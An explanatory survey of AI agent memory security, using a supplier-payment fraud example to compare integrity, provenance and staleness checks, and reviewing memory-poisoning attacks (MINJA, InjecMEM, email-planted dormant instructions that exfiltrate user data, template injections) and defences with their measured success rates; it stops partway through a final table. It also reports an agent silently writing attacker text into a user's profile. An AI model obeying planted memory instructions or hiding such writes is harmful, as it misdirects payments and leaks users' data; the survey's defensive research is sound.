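# Verifying agent memory: integrity, access policies, privacy and real-time checks on reasoning

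## What agent memory is and what can be verified about it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to predict and produce text, carries out a task step by step and calls tools such as web search, email or a payment system. The model works from its context window, a limited span of text that holds the user's request, the conversation so far and the results of each tool call. Without memory, an agent starts every session afresh. Agent memory is the information an agent stores in one session and can use in a later one, such as a customer's preferences, facts about a project, or a procedure that worked last time.

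In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the action an agent chooses at each step as *a* = π(*o*, *m*, *Q*), where *o* is what the agent currently observes, *m* is what it has retrieved from memory, *Q* is the task, and π is the model's way of turning these into an action. If the agent has no memory, *m* is empty and anyone who wants to know why it did something can look at the task and what it currently observes, but if it has memory, part of the explanation may lie in a session that ended weeks ago.

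Suppose a company's purchasing assistant reads supplier correspondence and prepares payments. It reads an email, apparently from a regular supplier, announcing a new bank account. It saves a note with the supplier's name and the new account number, and the session ends. Three weeks later, an employee opens a new session and asks the assistant to pay that supplier's latest invoice. The assistant searches its memory, finds the note and fills in the account number. By then the email is no longer in the context window, and the employee may never have seen it. Up to this point, the assistant behaves the same way whether the email was genuine or fraudulent.

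### The memory lifecycle

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the memory lifecycle into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. Most of its authors are at the memory vendor MemTensor.

The assistant writes the supplier note when it condenses the email, without anyone having to ask. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four triggers for a write, and only one is an explicit instruction to remember something. The others are a standing policy of keeping useful information, an automatic summary of a long session, and the agent's judgment that a finished task is worth saving as a reusable procedure. The system then stores the note and may index it, merge it with other entries about the supplier, compress it or eventually discard it. During retrieval,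 the system copies stored entries into the context window, usually choosing those that resemble the current request. In the execution phase, the retrieved entries shape the agent's plan and its tool calls, in this case the payment.

Principals can also share memory. A principal is any person, agent or service that a system can identify and give permissions to. In this company's systems, the employee, the assistant and the accounting software are principals, but the unknown author of the email is not. One deployed example of sharing is Claude Tag, a product of the AI company Anthropic that works inside a team's channels. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, everyone in the workspace shares the memory from public channels, while each private channel has its own store. Deletion, the last stage of the cycle, takes more than removing one entry, since summaries, search indexes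 and logs may hold copies of its content.

### Kinds and forms of memory

Dash and colleagues sort long-term memory into three kinds. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as the supplier note. Experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, such as a bank transfer to this supplier that went through in May. Procedural memory holds instructions that the agent can load and follow, such as the steps for handling a change of bank details. They regard procedural memory as a higher-impact target than the other two because it directly governs what the agent does. The terms are not settled, and Hu and colleagues instead use factual, experiential and working memory, where working memory is the workspace for the current task.

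The same content can be stored in different ways, the simplest being a directory of text files. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a directory that Claude models check before starting a task, and where they can view, create, edit and delete files across sessions. The model only requests each operation, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer controls. The model reads whatever text comes back, so nothing in this setup itself would alert it if someone had edited a file between sessions.

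A vector store converts each entry into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the query in the same way and returns the entries whose lists are closest to it. A graph store keeps entities and the relations between them. For example, the supplier is one node and the bank account is another, with a link from the first to the second.

Summaries, by contrast, are made because context windows fill up. Vendors call this compaction. In the version that AWS's *Compaction* documents, the system generates a summary when the conversation passes a set length. Later requests drop every message before the summary and continue from it. If the summary leaves out that the account number came from an unconfirmed email, the agent can no longer learn this from its context. Anthropic recommends using memory files alongside compaction for information that must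 be kept.

Besides entries and summaries, an agent carries forward plans, working files and cached model state, which consists of the internal numbers a model computes while reading and which some systems keep to save time. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which reusing such a cache could lead to different decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text, a difference that an auditor who reads only the text would miss.

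### Why memory prolongs a prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison identified the problem in 2022. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem* traces it to the architecture of language models, which take in trusted instructions and untrusted data as one sequence, with no mechanism to mark which parts have authority.

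An attacker needs only one successful write to an agent's memory, as Dash and colleagues point out, because later sessions retrieve the entry and treat it as trusted prior knowledge. If the agent had no memory, the hostile text would have to be in the context window every time it was to have an effect. A filter that inspects the later session finds a routine request from an employee.

Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store false or hostile content that influences it later. It does not require an injected instruction. The supplier email may contain only a false statement, in the same form that hundreds of honest suppliers use.

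### Five questions about one note

"Memory integrity" can mean several things. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, a 2025 Schneier on Security essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, first defines integrity as a guarantee against unauthorised modification, with every transformation verifiable, and then describes it as information being accurate, unaltered and consistent over time. These definitions differ because an unaltered record can be inaccurate. The essay also separates the integrity of inputs, processing, storage and context. For agent memory, it helps to ask five questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

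| Question | Applied to the supplier note, three weeks later |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the stored bytes? | Is the account number in the store the one the assistant wrote? |
| Is the recorded origin right? | If the note names the supplier as its source, did the supplier send the email, or did somebody else send it in the supplier's name? |
| Is the content true? | Did the supplier really move to this account? |
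| Is it still current? | Does the supplier use the account today, or has it moved again since? |
| May the agent use it for this action? | Do the company's rules let an account number that arrived by email direct this payment? |

Cryptographic methods can show whether a stored note's bytes have changed, given some assumptions about who holds the keys, but they can't show whether the note is true. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026), an independent researcher's draft, separates retention, authorisation, integrity and truth, and claims cryptographic support for only the first three, because a system can correctly sign a false claim and a correct claim can become obsolete. A note can also be true even though its bytes have changed, for example when a clerk notices a mistyped digit and corrects it directly in the database.

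Unchanged bytes also don't guarantee that the note was a fair record to begin with. Lin and colleagues observe that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They describe a test, PASB, in which a user made a claim in one session and the stored notes sometimes expressed it more confidently than the user had. When the experimenters edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less in later sessions. The user's uncertainty was lost when the notes were written, so comparing the stored bytes with the bytes originally written cannot detect the change.

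The question about origin calls for provenance, a record of where an entry came from and which earlier entries it derives from. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a sample entry with its content, a signature, and a provenance block that links the entry to the user's intent and the tool call that produced it. The signature alone would prove little about the supplier, because the assistant wrote the note and its key (or that of its memory service) validly signs it, with no involvement from the sender of the email. *MemLineage* (2026) lists four security goals, and signatures by themselves meet only the goal that every entry must come from a registered key. They do not keep track of an entry's untrusted ancestors or hold back sensitive actions that depend on them.

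A note can be false even when its provenance is complete and correct. If the email did come from the supplier's own mailbox, a criminal may have taken over that mailbox, or the supplier's bookkeeper may have mistyped the account number. The assistant could also record the wrong source for a change that is correct, for example by filing a genuine account number as something the employee told it. Checking whether the content is true requires evidence from outside the note, such as a call to the supplier on a number the company already had.

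A memory entry can be true when it is stored and outdated later. Similarity search is poor at detecting this, because an outdated entry about a supplier's bank account matches a query about that account as closely as a current one does. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval, when the system had to answer, returned superseded values 15–40% of the time on four benchmarks. The paper proposes MemStrata, which uses a fixed rule to retire an old fact when a new one has the same subject and relation but a different value. In the paper's own tests, this brought the error close to zero.

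The rule needs a new fact that visibly replaces the old one, and often there is none. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later having broken a leg, and then asks for a commuting plan. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, it recognised the outdated belief 92% of the time if the question asked about it directly, but only 30% of the time if the question took the old belief for granted. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But the employee's request to pay the supplier is the harder kind of question, because it assumes that whatever account is on file is right.

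Always trusting the newest statement would be dangerous here. The supplier email is itself an update, so a fraudster could use one to make the system discard the correct account number. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) concludes that text does not gain authority by claiming to be a correction, and that the system supplying the text must establish its origin and scope.

The remaining check is whether the agent is permitted to use an entry. Even a correct and current account number may be off limits for a payment if the company requires a person to confirm new bank details first. An auditor checking where last year's payments went, however, needs the outdated number. Lin and colleagues place three decisions between retrieval and action: whether each entry is eligible for the current request, whether the eligible entries are compatible with one another, and whether the operation is permitted and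 its preconditions hold.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds some of these distinctions into software. The system deals with an agent that leaves a team and rejoins after four teammates have changed the shared plans. Each remembered item must pass separate gates for authorisation, time, applicability to the task and provenance. The provenance gate checks that a receipt ties the item to its source, but not that the source was right. On one benchmark, derived from group discussions that spread errors, the system kept 92.6–98.3% of the valid information available and rejected 98.4–99.5% of the invalid. It brought no consistent gain on another benchmark, where updates openly replaced old facts. Xiong and colleagues also ran their own reimplementation of MemStrata on the harder half of the cycling-style scenarios, where it did about as well as a plain memory with two models and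 somewhat worse with a third. The exact margins deserve some caution because they were testing their own system against rivals, but the pattern fits the rule's design, which handles stated replacements and has little information to use when the change is implicit.

### Checking memory and checking reasoning

Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or act. In the payment example, the trace might read, "The invoice is due, the amount matches the order, and the account on file is the one in the note, so pay that account." A check on reasoning examines these steps, while a check on memory examines the note used in them.

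The example trace has no flaw, but if the note is false, the money goes to a thief. Schneier on Security observes that agents in general can interpret their inputs accurately, produce the corresponding output, and still be fully corrupt. It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure, in which the note is genuine and current but the model confuses two suppliers with similar names or skips the confirmation that the company requires. Even a perfect memory check would not detect either mistake.

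Chao and colleagues measured something close to this second failure in LightMem, a memory framework. When a task depended on an updated fact without mentioning it, and LightMem had retrieved the update, it still answered wrongly 78.6% of the time. It had usually retrieved the outdated entry too, so the error came partly from memory, but the model had the information it needed to answer correctly.

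The two checks overlap in one case, when an agent saves its reasoning to memory. Hu and colleagues list reasoning traces among the materials from which agents form memories. If an agent saves the conclusion "account verified, safe to pay" in one session, that conclusion becomes a memory entry in the next, and all five questions apply to it.

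## How false content gets into memory

The fraud in the supplier example works only if the assistant writes the false account number to memory, retrieves it when the invoice comes up, and uses it in a payment. Researchers have built attacks that achieve all three steps, differing mainly in the access they require. In the earliest attacks, the attacker had to be able to edit the memory store, while in several recent ones the attacker only has to send an email that the agent will read.

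### Editing the store, or only asking questions

In AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024), the attacker has direct access to the memory store and plants records tied to a trigger, a particular piece of text. The agent retrieves and imitates those records whenever a request contains the trigger. According to *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das et al., 2026), the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the records poisoned. But someone who can edit the store and also get a trigger into another person's request already has a good deal of control over the system.

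*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who only sends queries to an agent whose memory all users share. Suppose the attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's data when someone asks about patient A. He asks a normal question about A and adds a made-up reason for looking under B. The agent repeats that reason in its own reasoning, and the system saves the question and reasoning together as an example for future tasks. The attacker then asks more questions about A, shortening the added reason each time until he adds nothing. By then the agent produces the false reasoning itself by imitating its saved examples. The memory now holds an innocent question paired with false reasoning, which the agent will retrieve when a clinician asks a similar question.

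Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, and the agents followed it on 76.8% of later queries about the victim. The second figure ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers in MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to 98.9% for a web-shopping agent. MINJA depends on users sharing a memory store. Dong and colleagues note that if each user has a separate store, an attacker could still hijack an account, but that requires a break-in, which MINJA otherwise avoids.

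### One message

MINJA requires a series of queries. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires only a single message, which the memory system logs like any other. A long passage in the message covers the vocabulary of a chosen topic, such as health, so that later questions on the topic retrieve the message. A short command then pushes the model towards an output the attacker chose in advance.

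The command is the hardest part to write because the attacker can't know which other memories will surround it or where it will appear in the prompt. Tian and colleagues found it with an automated search that used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each piece of the command would alter the probability of the target output. The search averaged over many invented prompts and positions. Three established attack methods that lack this averaging never succeeded in the same test.

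Computing gradients requires access to a model's internals, though not to those of the agent's memory system. An attacker may need only a smaller published relative of the model a company runs. A command tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family, failed completely on the 14-billion version. But when Tian and colleagues tuned one on the 1.5- and 7-billion versions together, it worked on the 14-billion version in 64.2% of the cases where the agent retrieved it. Commands did not carry over to a family the attacker had not tuned for, and all the models were small. The attack also suits systems that store conversations verbatim, since rewriting messages before saving them may destroy the command.

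### Content the agent reads while working

The fraudster targeting the purchasing assistant has no account on the system and never talks to the agent. Piet and colleagues study an attacker in this position. The attacker sends one email, which the agent reads while handling the inbox, and the email leaves a dormant instruction in the agent's memory. When the user mentions a sensitive subject weeks later, the instruction causes the agent to email the attacker what the user said.

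The researchers built a simulated email assistant and gave it four kinds of memory in turn: an explicit list of notes, the memory framework Mem0 (which uses a model to extract facts from each conversation), a searchable index of past conversations, and the plain conversation history, cut to fit the context window. The sensitive subjects were finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity. For each subject and memory type, an evolutionary search rewrote the attack email over many rounds, with one model proposing variants and another criticising the failures. The search used one training case, and the researchers then tested the best email on four unseen cases. The attacker knew the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, but not the model's weights.

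With 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive conversation, the attack succeeded in 80–100% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory type. On GPT-5-mini, success ranged from 15% with the explicit list to 85% with Mem0. Emails tuned for GPT-5-mini still worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of cases with the searchable index, but in none with Mem0. These percentages appear to be based on 20 cases each (five subjects with four test cases each), so a single case would shift them by five points. Success also depended heavily on the order of the harmless sessions. When the researchers shuffled the sessions 20 times, success rates for the searchable index had a standard deviation of 43 points.

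They also tested four defences. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions, with the memory types in the order list / Mem0 / index / history. The last column averages success over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Ordinary tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 80 / 85 / 100 | 74 / 94 / 99 / 86 |
| Store only what the user wrote | not applicable / 10 / 5 / 5 | not applicable / 76 / 89 / 75 |
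| Store nothing from a session in which the agent has read the inbox | 0 / 5 / 5 / 0 | 54 / 66 / 71 / 57 |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85 / 20 / 30 / not applicable | 59 / 79 / 89 / not applicable |
| Block sending once a session has touched the inbox or a memory derived from it | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 51 / 65 / 71 / 57 |

The last defence has a proof, and its scores of zero do not depend on how the model behaves. However, it prevents the assistant from reading an email and answering it in the same session unless the user steps in. Storing only the user's words has a smaller downside on average, but the assistant then forgets any plan it drew up itself. The length limit did not help the explicit list, because the search found emails short enough to fit.

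A single template can also work across many documents and goals. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested one on six models, using 700 pairs of document and goal. The template was hidden in news articles, legal filings, code and other material, and was meant to make the model store an invented fact about the user. When the models wrote their own memories, GPT-5.5 stored the false preference or belief in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. For goals about the agent's actions, such as how it handles files, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5%. Part of the difference between the models comes from the software around them. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when it received documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

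The user may not see false content enter the agent's memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) documents a run of OpenClaw, a personal agent, using GPT-5.4. One of the user's four unread emails came from an attacker and was disguised as a note the user had sent to himself. When asked for a summary, the agent summarized only the other three emails and wrote the attacker's text into the user's permanent profile. The chat window showed only the summary. The write was visible in the session transcript, which few users would open.

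### Which kinds of write are easiest to exploit

Dash and colleagues tested attacks on all four write triggers described earlier. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases across seven domains, including email, web browsing and running code. After each task, a judging model checks whether the false content is in memory. If it is, they ask the agent a related question in a new session, and the judging model checks whether the content affects the response. They used the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B to run the benchmark on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, the second of which also writes its own procedures.

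In the table, "written" is the share of all cases and "used" is the share of written cases. The last column is the product of the two, which Dash and colleagues do not report.

| Attack | OpenClaw: written / used (%) | HERMES: written / used (%) | Written and used: OpenClaw / HERMES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.25 / 44.23 | 42.67 / 86.33 | 8.1 / 36.8 |
| Instruction that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 67.89 / 13.79 | 76.00 / 92.76 | 9.4 / 70.5 |
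| Repetition, so that a summary treats the claim as important | 45.10 / 11.31 | 85.17 / 69.86 | 5.1 / 59.5 |
| Plausible false fact, with no instruction | 8.33 / 5.93 | 64.50 / 42.12 | 0.5 / 27.2 |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67 / 11.72 | 73.33 / 35.45 | 3.7 / 26.0 |
| Task that the agent saves as a procedure | not supported | 58.33 / 61.67 | – / 36.0 |

Both agents use the same model, so the large differences must come from their design. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep, and it summarises after only 2,200 characters. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search for them. The same features that help an agent on long tasks also help an attacker.

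The supplier email corresponds to the plausible false fact. OpenClaw almost always resisted this attack, but HERMES stored the claim in nearly two thirds of cases. Such claims are also hard for content filters to catch. Dash and colleagues tried four detectors built for prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84.44% of attacks with telltale wording and 42.50% of those without it, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. The weakest, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks overall and flagged more than half of the harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting three of the detectors for memory attacks helped little. Results from the whole benchmark call for some caution because, for email, Slack and web pages, the researchers pasted the hostile text into the request as a labelled block of outside data, whereas in practice the agent would fetch it.

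### Why the success rates are not comparable

An attack on memory succeeds from end to end with probability

P(write) × P(retrieve, given the write) × P(use, given the write and retrieval).

Papers use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Tian and colleagues report 76.6% on MemoryOS, a layered memory system, but they count only queries that retrieved the planted message. They list a retrieval rate of 46.5% and a joint rate, which requires both retrieval and the target output, of 35.6%. These figures are consistent, since the joint rate should equal the retrieval rate times the success rate after retrieval. The figures for MemGPT, the other system they tested, are also consistent, as 37.2% times 48.6% gives the joint rate of 18.1%.

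Even the joint rate doesn't show how often the attack succeeds at any particular point, because it uses an average retrieval rate. On MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the planted message for 61.4% of first questions on the topic, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. The 46.5% retrieval rate is the plain average of these three numbers. If the attack still succeeded 76.6% of the time when the message was retrieved, it would succeed on about 27% of the first fifty questions.

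| Source | What the headline rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Later queries about the victim that follow the false reasoning | 76.8% |
| Tian and colleagues | Target outputs, once the agent has retrieved the message | 76.6% |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Harmful agent actions, once the agent has retrieved the false memory for a related task | 60–89% |
| Piet and colleagues | User data that reaches the attacker after 100 sessions | 15–100% |
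| Dash and colleagues | False entries written, whether or not the agent ever uses them | 34.25% (OpenClaw), 66.67% (HERMES) |

The first three rows report different results that are easy to confuse. *Hidden in Memory* itself describes the 60–89% figure inconsistently, as a retrieval rate in its introduction but as the rate of use after retrieval in its abstract and results. The difference between these rates is clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a separate program managed the memory, the model's sessions led to a stored false memory about actions in 5.5% of cases. The system retrieved such memories for 94% of related tasks, and the model then acted on them 60% of the time. The product of these three rates is about 3%, which matches the bottom of the 3.0–66.0% end-to-end range that Pulipaka and colleagues report for the six models.

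All these rates also depend on the user asking about the subject the attack targets. In *Hidden in Memory*, the end-to-end rates fell to 5% or less for unrelated requests. Piet and colleagues also put more effort into their attacks, tuning a new email for each subject, memory type and defence, while Pulipaka and colleagues reused one template everywhere. A lower rate in the second study therefore doesn't show that its systems were safer.

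### Corruption without an attacker

False content can enter memory without an attack. In the PASB test described earlier, agents sometimes stored a user's tentative claim as more certain than the user had stated it. The weaknesses that Dash and colleagues identify would also let honest mistakes through. If a summary treats repetition as a sign of importance, an error that three people copy from one another will look more important than a correction sent once. An agent that refines its own procedures counts every step that ran without an error message as validated, so it keeps unnecessary or wrong steps that cause no error, and later steps may come to depend on them.

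The order of events may also affect what an agent remembers. The 2026 preprint *MemForm* examines this effect in the consolidation of experiences. Mem0, for instance, compares each new fact with those already stored and resolves any contradiction immediately. An agent that receives a rumour before the official announcement could plausibly end up with a different memory from one that receives the announcement first. This kind of corruption is hard for the company to guard against because it involves no hostile text to filter and no outsider to block.

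### How real the threat is

Most known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Piet and colleagues list several against ChatGPT and Gemini, and note that such demonstrations tended to surface briefly before the vendor patched the flaw. Cisco disclosed a memory compromise in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was also fixed. These cases show that deployed products had exploitable weaknesses, but not how often criminals use them.

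Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose these attempts from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the attack carries over to real products but are weak evidence of how often a new attempt would succeed.

In early 2026, Microsoft's Defender security researchers used production traffic to report on attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. These attempts apparently had a commercial aim and did not come from researchers testing a defence. However, the traffic does not show whether an assistant stored a given recommendation or whether anyone bought something because of it.

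The strongest reason to doubt MINJA comes from Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), who call its original conditions idealised in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. They repeated the attack on a health-record agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to 6.67% and zero respectively. They conclude that the attack would be very hard on real hospital systems, which hold far more records.

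This correction is useful but narrow, because the later study tested the attack on one pair of patients with one question. The result also depended on how many records the agent retrieved. With ten instead of three, success on GPT-4o-mini rose again to 38%. Dong and colleagues had found something similar. As they raised harmless queries from 25 to 100, success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on a second medical database and in the web shop. Their harmless queries did not mention the victim, whereas two of the six records in the later study did. Genuine records on the same subject seem to protect an agent much better than a large memory does.

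The email attacks have not been fully tested against genuine memories on the same subject. Piet and colleagues filled the interval with 100 sessions that avoided the sensitive subjects, so genuine memories about the user's taxes, for example, never competed with the planted one. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack through tools needed the agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

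The purchasing assistant probably has genuine notes about its supplier, including the old account number. These notes may protect it less than the patient records did, because the fraudulent email is written as an update to them.

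## Screening memories by their content

The purchasing assistant could check the note about the supplier's new bank account before saving it, or three weeks later, before using it. A check at write time examines each entry once. *MEMSAD* (2026) proposes such a check and reports that it takes about 2 milliseconds per entry. A check at retrieval runs at every request, but it can take into account what the employee has asked for and which other entries the search returned.

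### Rules and risk scores

The simplest filters match the text against fixed patterns and add up points. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article for the security company Forcepoint, Faizan proposes a filter between the agent and its long-term storage. An entry gets 30 points for phrases such as "from now on", 30 if it names a domain, contact or vendor that is new to the organisation, 40 if it contradicts an existing entry, and 20 if it changes payment instructions or other sensitive details. An unknown web page also counts as a high-risk source, but the article gives no score for it. If the total is high, the system rejects the entry, quarantines it, marks it as untrusted or asks the user to confirm it.

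The supplier note would score at least 60 because it contradicts the old account number and concerns payments. A genuine change of account would score 60 too, so Faizan wants the system to hold a contradictory entry until the user confirms it. This is a vendor's proposal, and the article reports no test results. Its demonstration program also uses different rules, with no contradiction check and no payment category. The program blocks only entries that score 50 or more, so it would not block a plain note of a supplier's new account number, which would get 25 points for lacking the user's confirmation.

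Attackers who know which patterns a filter looks for can word entries to avoid them. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) reports that SENTINEL, a filter for forged reasoning entries, protected none of the models tested once an attacking model had the filter's list of signals and could reword the entries.

### A model as judge

A language model can judge an entry by its meaning instead of its wording, either when the entry is written or when it is retrieved. For example, the baseline auditor in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) takes all the retrieved entries and returns a cleaned version.

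*MemMorph* (2026) tested a judge against fluent, invented experience records that steer an agent's choice of tools. The judge lowered the attack success rate by 23.7 percentage points, more than a classifier or a filter for improbable text did, but the attack still succeeded on over half the tasks. The planted records looked like ordinary experience, so the judge had little reason to reject them.

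### Comparing the conclusions that memories lead to

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, try to avoid this problem by judging what each memory leads the agent to conclude. Their example is the rule "always prioritize urgent-looking emails", which seems reasonable until a phishing email arrives. A-MemGuard works as follows:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request.
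2. For each memory separately, the model writes out how that memory bears on the request. It then reduces this explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. A scoring function measures how far each path diverges from the others. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system drops the memory that produced the path.
4. The system saves the divergent path in a separate store of "lessons".
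5. The agent plans its action from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise it before acting.

Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95%, and by over 97% on a health-record agent. It cut the success of indirect attacks, in which one wrong result becomes a precedent for the next, by over 60%. It also had the highest accuracy on harmless tasks of all the defences they compared.

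A-MemGuard assumes that most of the memory is genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes the rival filter SENTINEL, argues that A-MemGuard works when an attacker plants few entries but fails when the attacker plants enough consistent forgeries to become the consensus. A-MemGuard also needs several memories to compare, so an adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) had to skip the check whenever there was only one record.

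In an outside test, *MAFIA* (2026) ran A-MemGuard's official checker on a medical database, with four records retrieved per query. The checker flagged 72–81% of the retrieved poisoned records, but also 41–48% of the genuine ones. The test may have been harsher than Wei and colleagues' assumption allows, because it used 90 poisoned records for each pair of patients. Even so, a company could hardly use a filter that discards nearly half of its genuine records.

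The purchasing assistant might retrieve three notes that support the old account and the one from the fraudulent email. The new note leads to a different payment, so A-MemGuard would probably drop it and stop the fraud. But if the supplier really had changed banks, the same comparison would drop the only correct note, and the system would save the correct conclusion as a lesson in what to avoid.

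### Records that do harm only together or later

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 hand-checked attacks of three kinds. In the simplest, one record carries the whole attack, such as a false address for a company's software service. A split attack is spread over several messages. For example, one mentions that there are two deployment environments, another that the newer one is faster, and a third gives its address, which belongs to the attacker. A dormant attack takes effect only when triggered, such as a record telling the agent to send a copy of the month-end report to an outside address.

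The table shows how often the later response matched the attacker's target. The last column gives the share of correct responses when nobody had planted anything.

| Defence | Single record (%) | Split (%) | Dormant (%) | All attacks (%) | Correct without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 94.4 |
| Consistency check at write time | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 20.1 | 93.7 |
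| Model as judge at write time | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 | 17.8 | 93.8 |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 | 52.4 | 94.0 |
| Several defences combined | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 10.7 | 93.8 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that write-time filters have a structural blind spot for split and dormant attacks. Their figures support this most clearly for split attacks. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the consistency check stopped about 90% of single-record ones but only 56% of split ones. The judge, however, stopped about three quarters of both single-record and dormant ones. Some dormant attacks can be detected at write time, since a standing order to copy reports to a stranger can look suspicious when the agent stores it.

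In a split attack, no fragment contains the harm. Gao and colleagues show this by removing records and running the task again. Let Δ₁ be the change in the response when they remove the first fragment, Δ₂ the change when they remove the second, and Δ₁₂ the change when they remove both. Their measure of interaction is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

If the attack needs both fragments, removing either one stops it completely. If a complete change counts as 1, then Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, whereas Ω is zero for two records that act independently. The hard part for the attacker is getting the agent to retrieve all the fragments at once. When the fragments had passed the write-time filters and the agent retrieved them together, they caused the harmful response in 83.6% of cases.

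*DriftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea as a defence, estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour. This can expose a harmful memory that looks normal, even when another memory looks more suspicious. The direct method takes a lot of computation because the system must replay the task once for every retrieved memory. Removing memories one at a time can also miss duplicates. If an attacker plants two copies of a false account number, removing only one doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

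### Plain false statements

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested a much simpler attack on Aegis, a memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. For each of 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, a model wrote three short exchanges stating a wrong answer, for example that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store. They contained no instructions, and nobody refined them against the system. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%.

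Aegis's filter refused none of the 360. It checks the format, looks for passwords and personal data, applies injection rules and queries a model. In another test, it caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections. The paper's abstract reports this figure with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless text containing suspicious words, but its results table gives 3.5% for that version of the filter. The 1.5% belongs to the version without the model, which caught 62.0% of the injections. All of that version's detections came from the check for passwords and personal data, because the attack texts contained strings that looked like credentials.

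Karunanidhi argues that improving this type of filter wouldn't help, because the filter would need the right answer, which would make the memory unnecessary. That is true of a filter that checks each entry alone, but a contradiction check, which Aegis's filter lacked, could have detected that memory held both 20 and 15. It still couldn't have determined which number was right, because people add and delete playlists.

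Aegis also ranks retrieved memories partly by the channel they came through. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust,

where trust is 0 for an untrusted channel and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted entry overtakes a trusted one if its similarity to the question is higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the weights Aegis shipped (*w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60), this margin is 0.175. The false memories repeated the wording of the questions and so gained 0.32 in similarity, which made the defence useless. Accuracy was 31.7%, statistically no different from having no defence.

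Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544, and tested what happened when other material came through untrusted channels.

| Untrusted material in memory | Accuracy without trust weighting (%) | Accuracy with the wider margin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false memories | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| The false memories and many harmless entries that answer none of the questions | 31.7 | 70.0 |
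| The true evidence, with no false memories | 85.8 | 4.2 |

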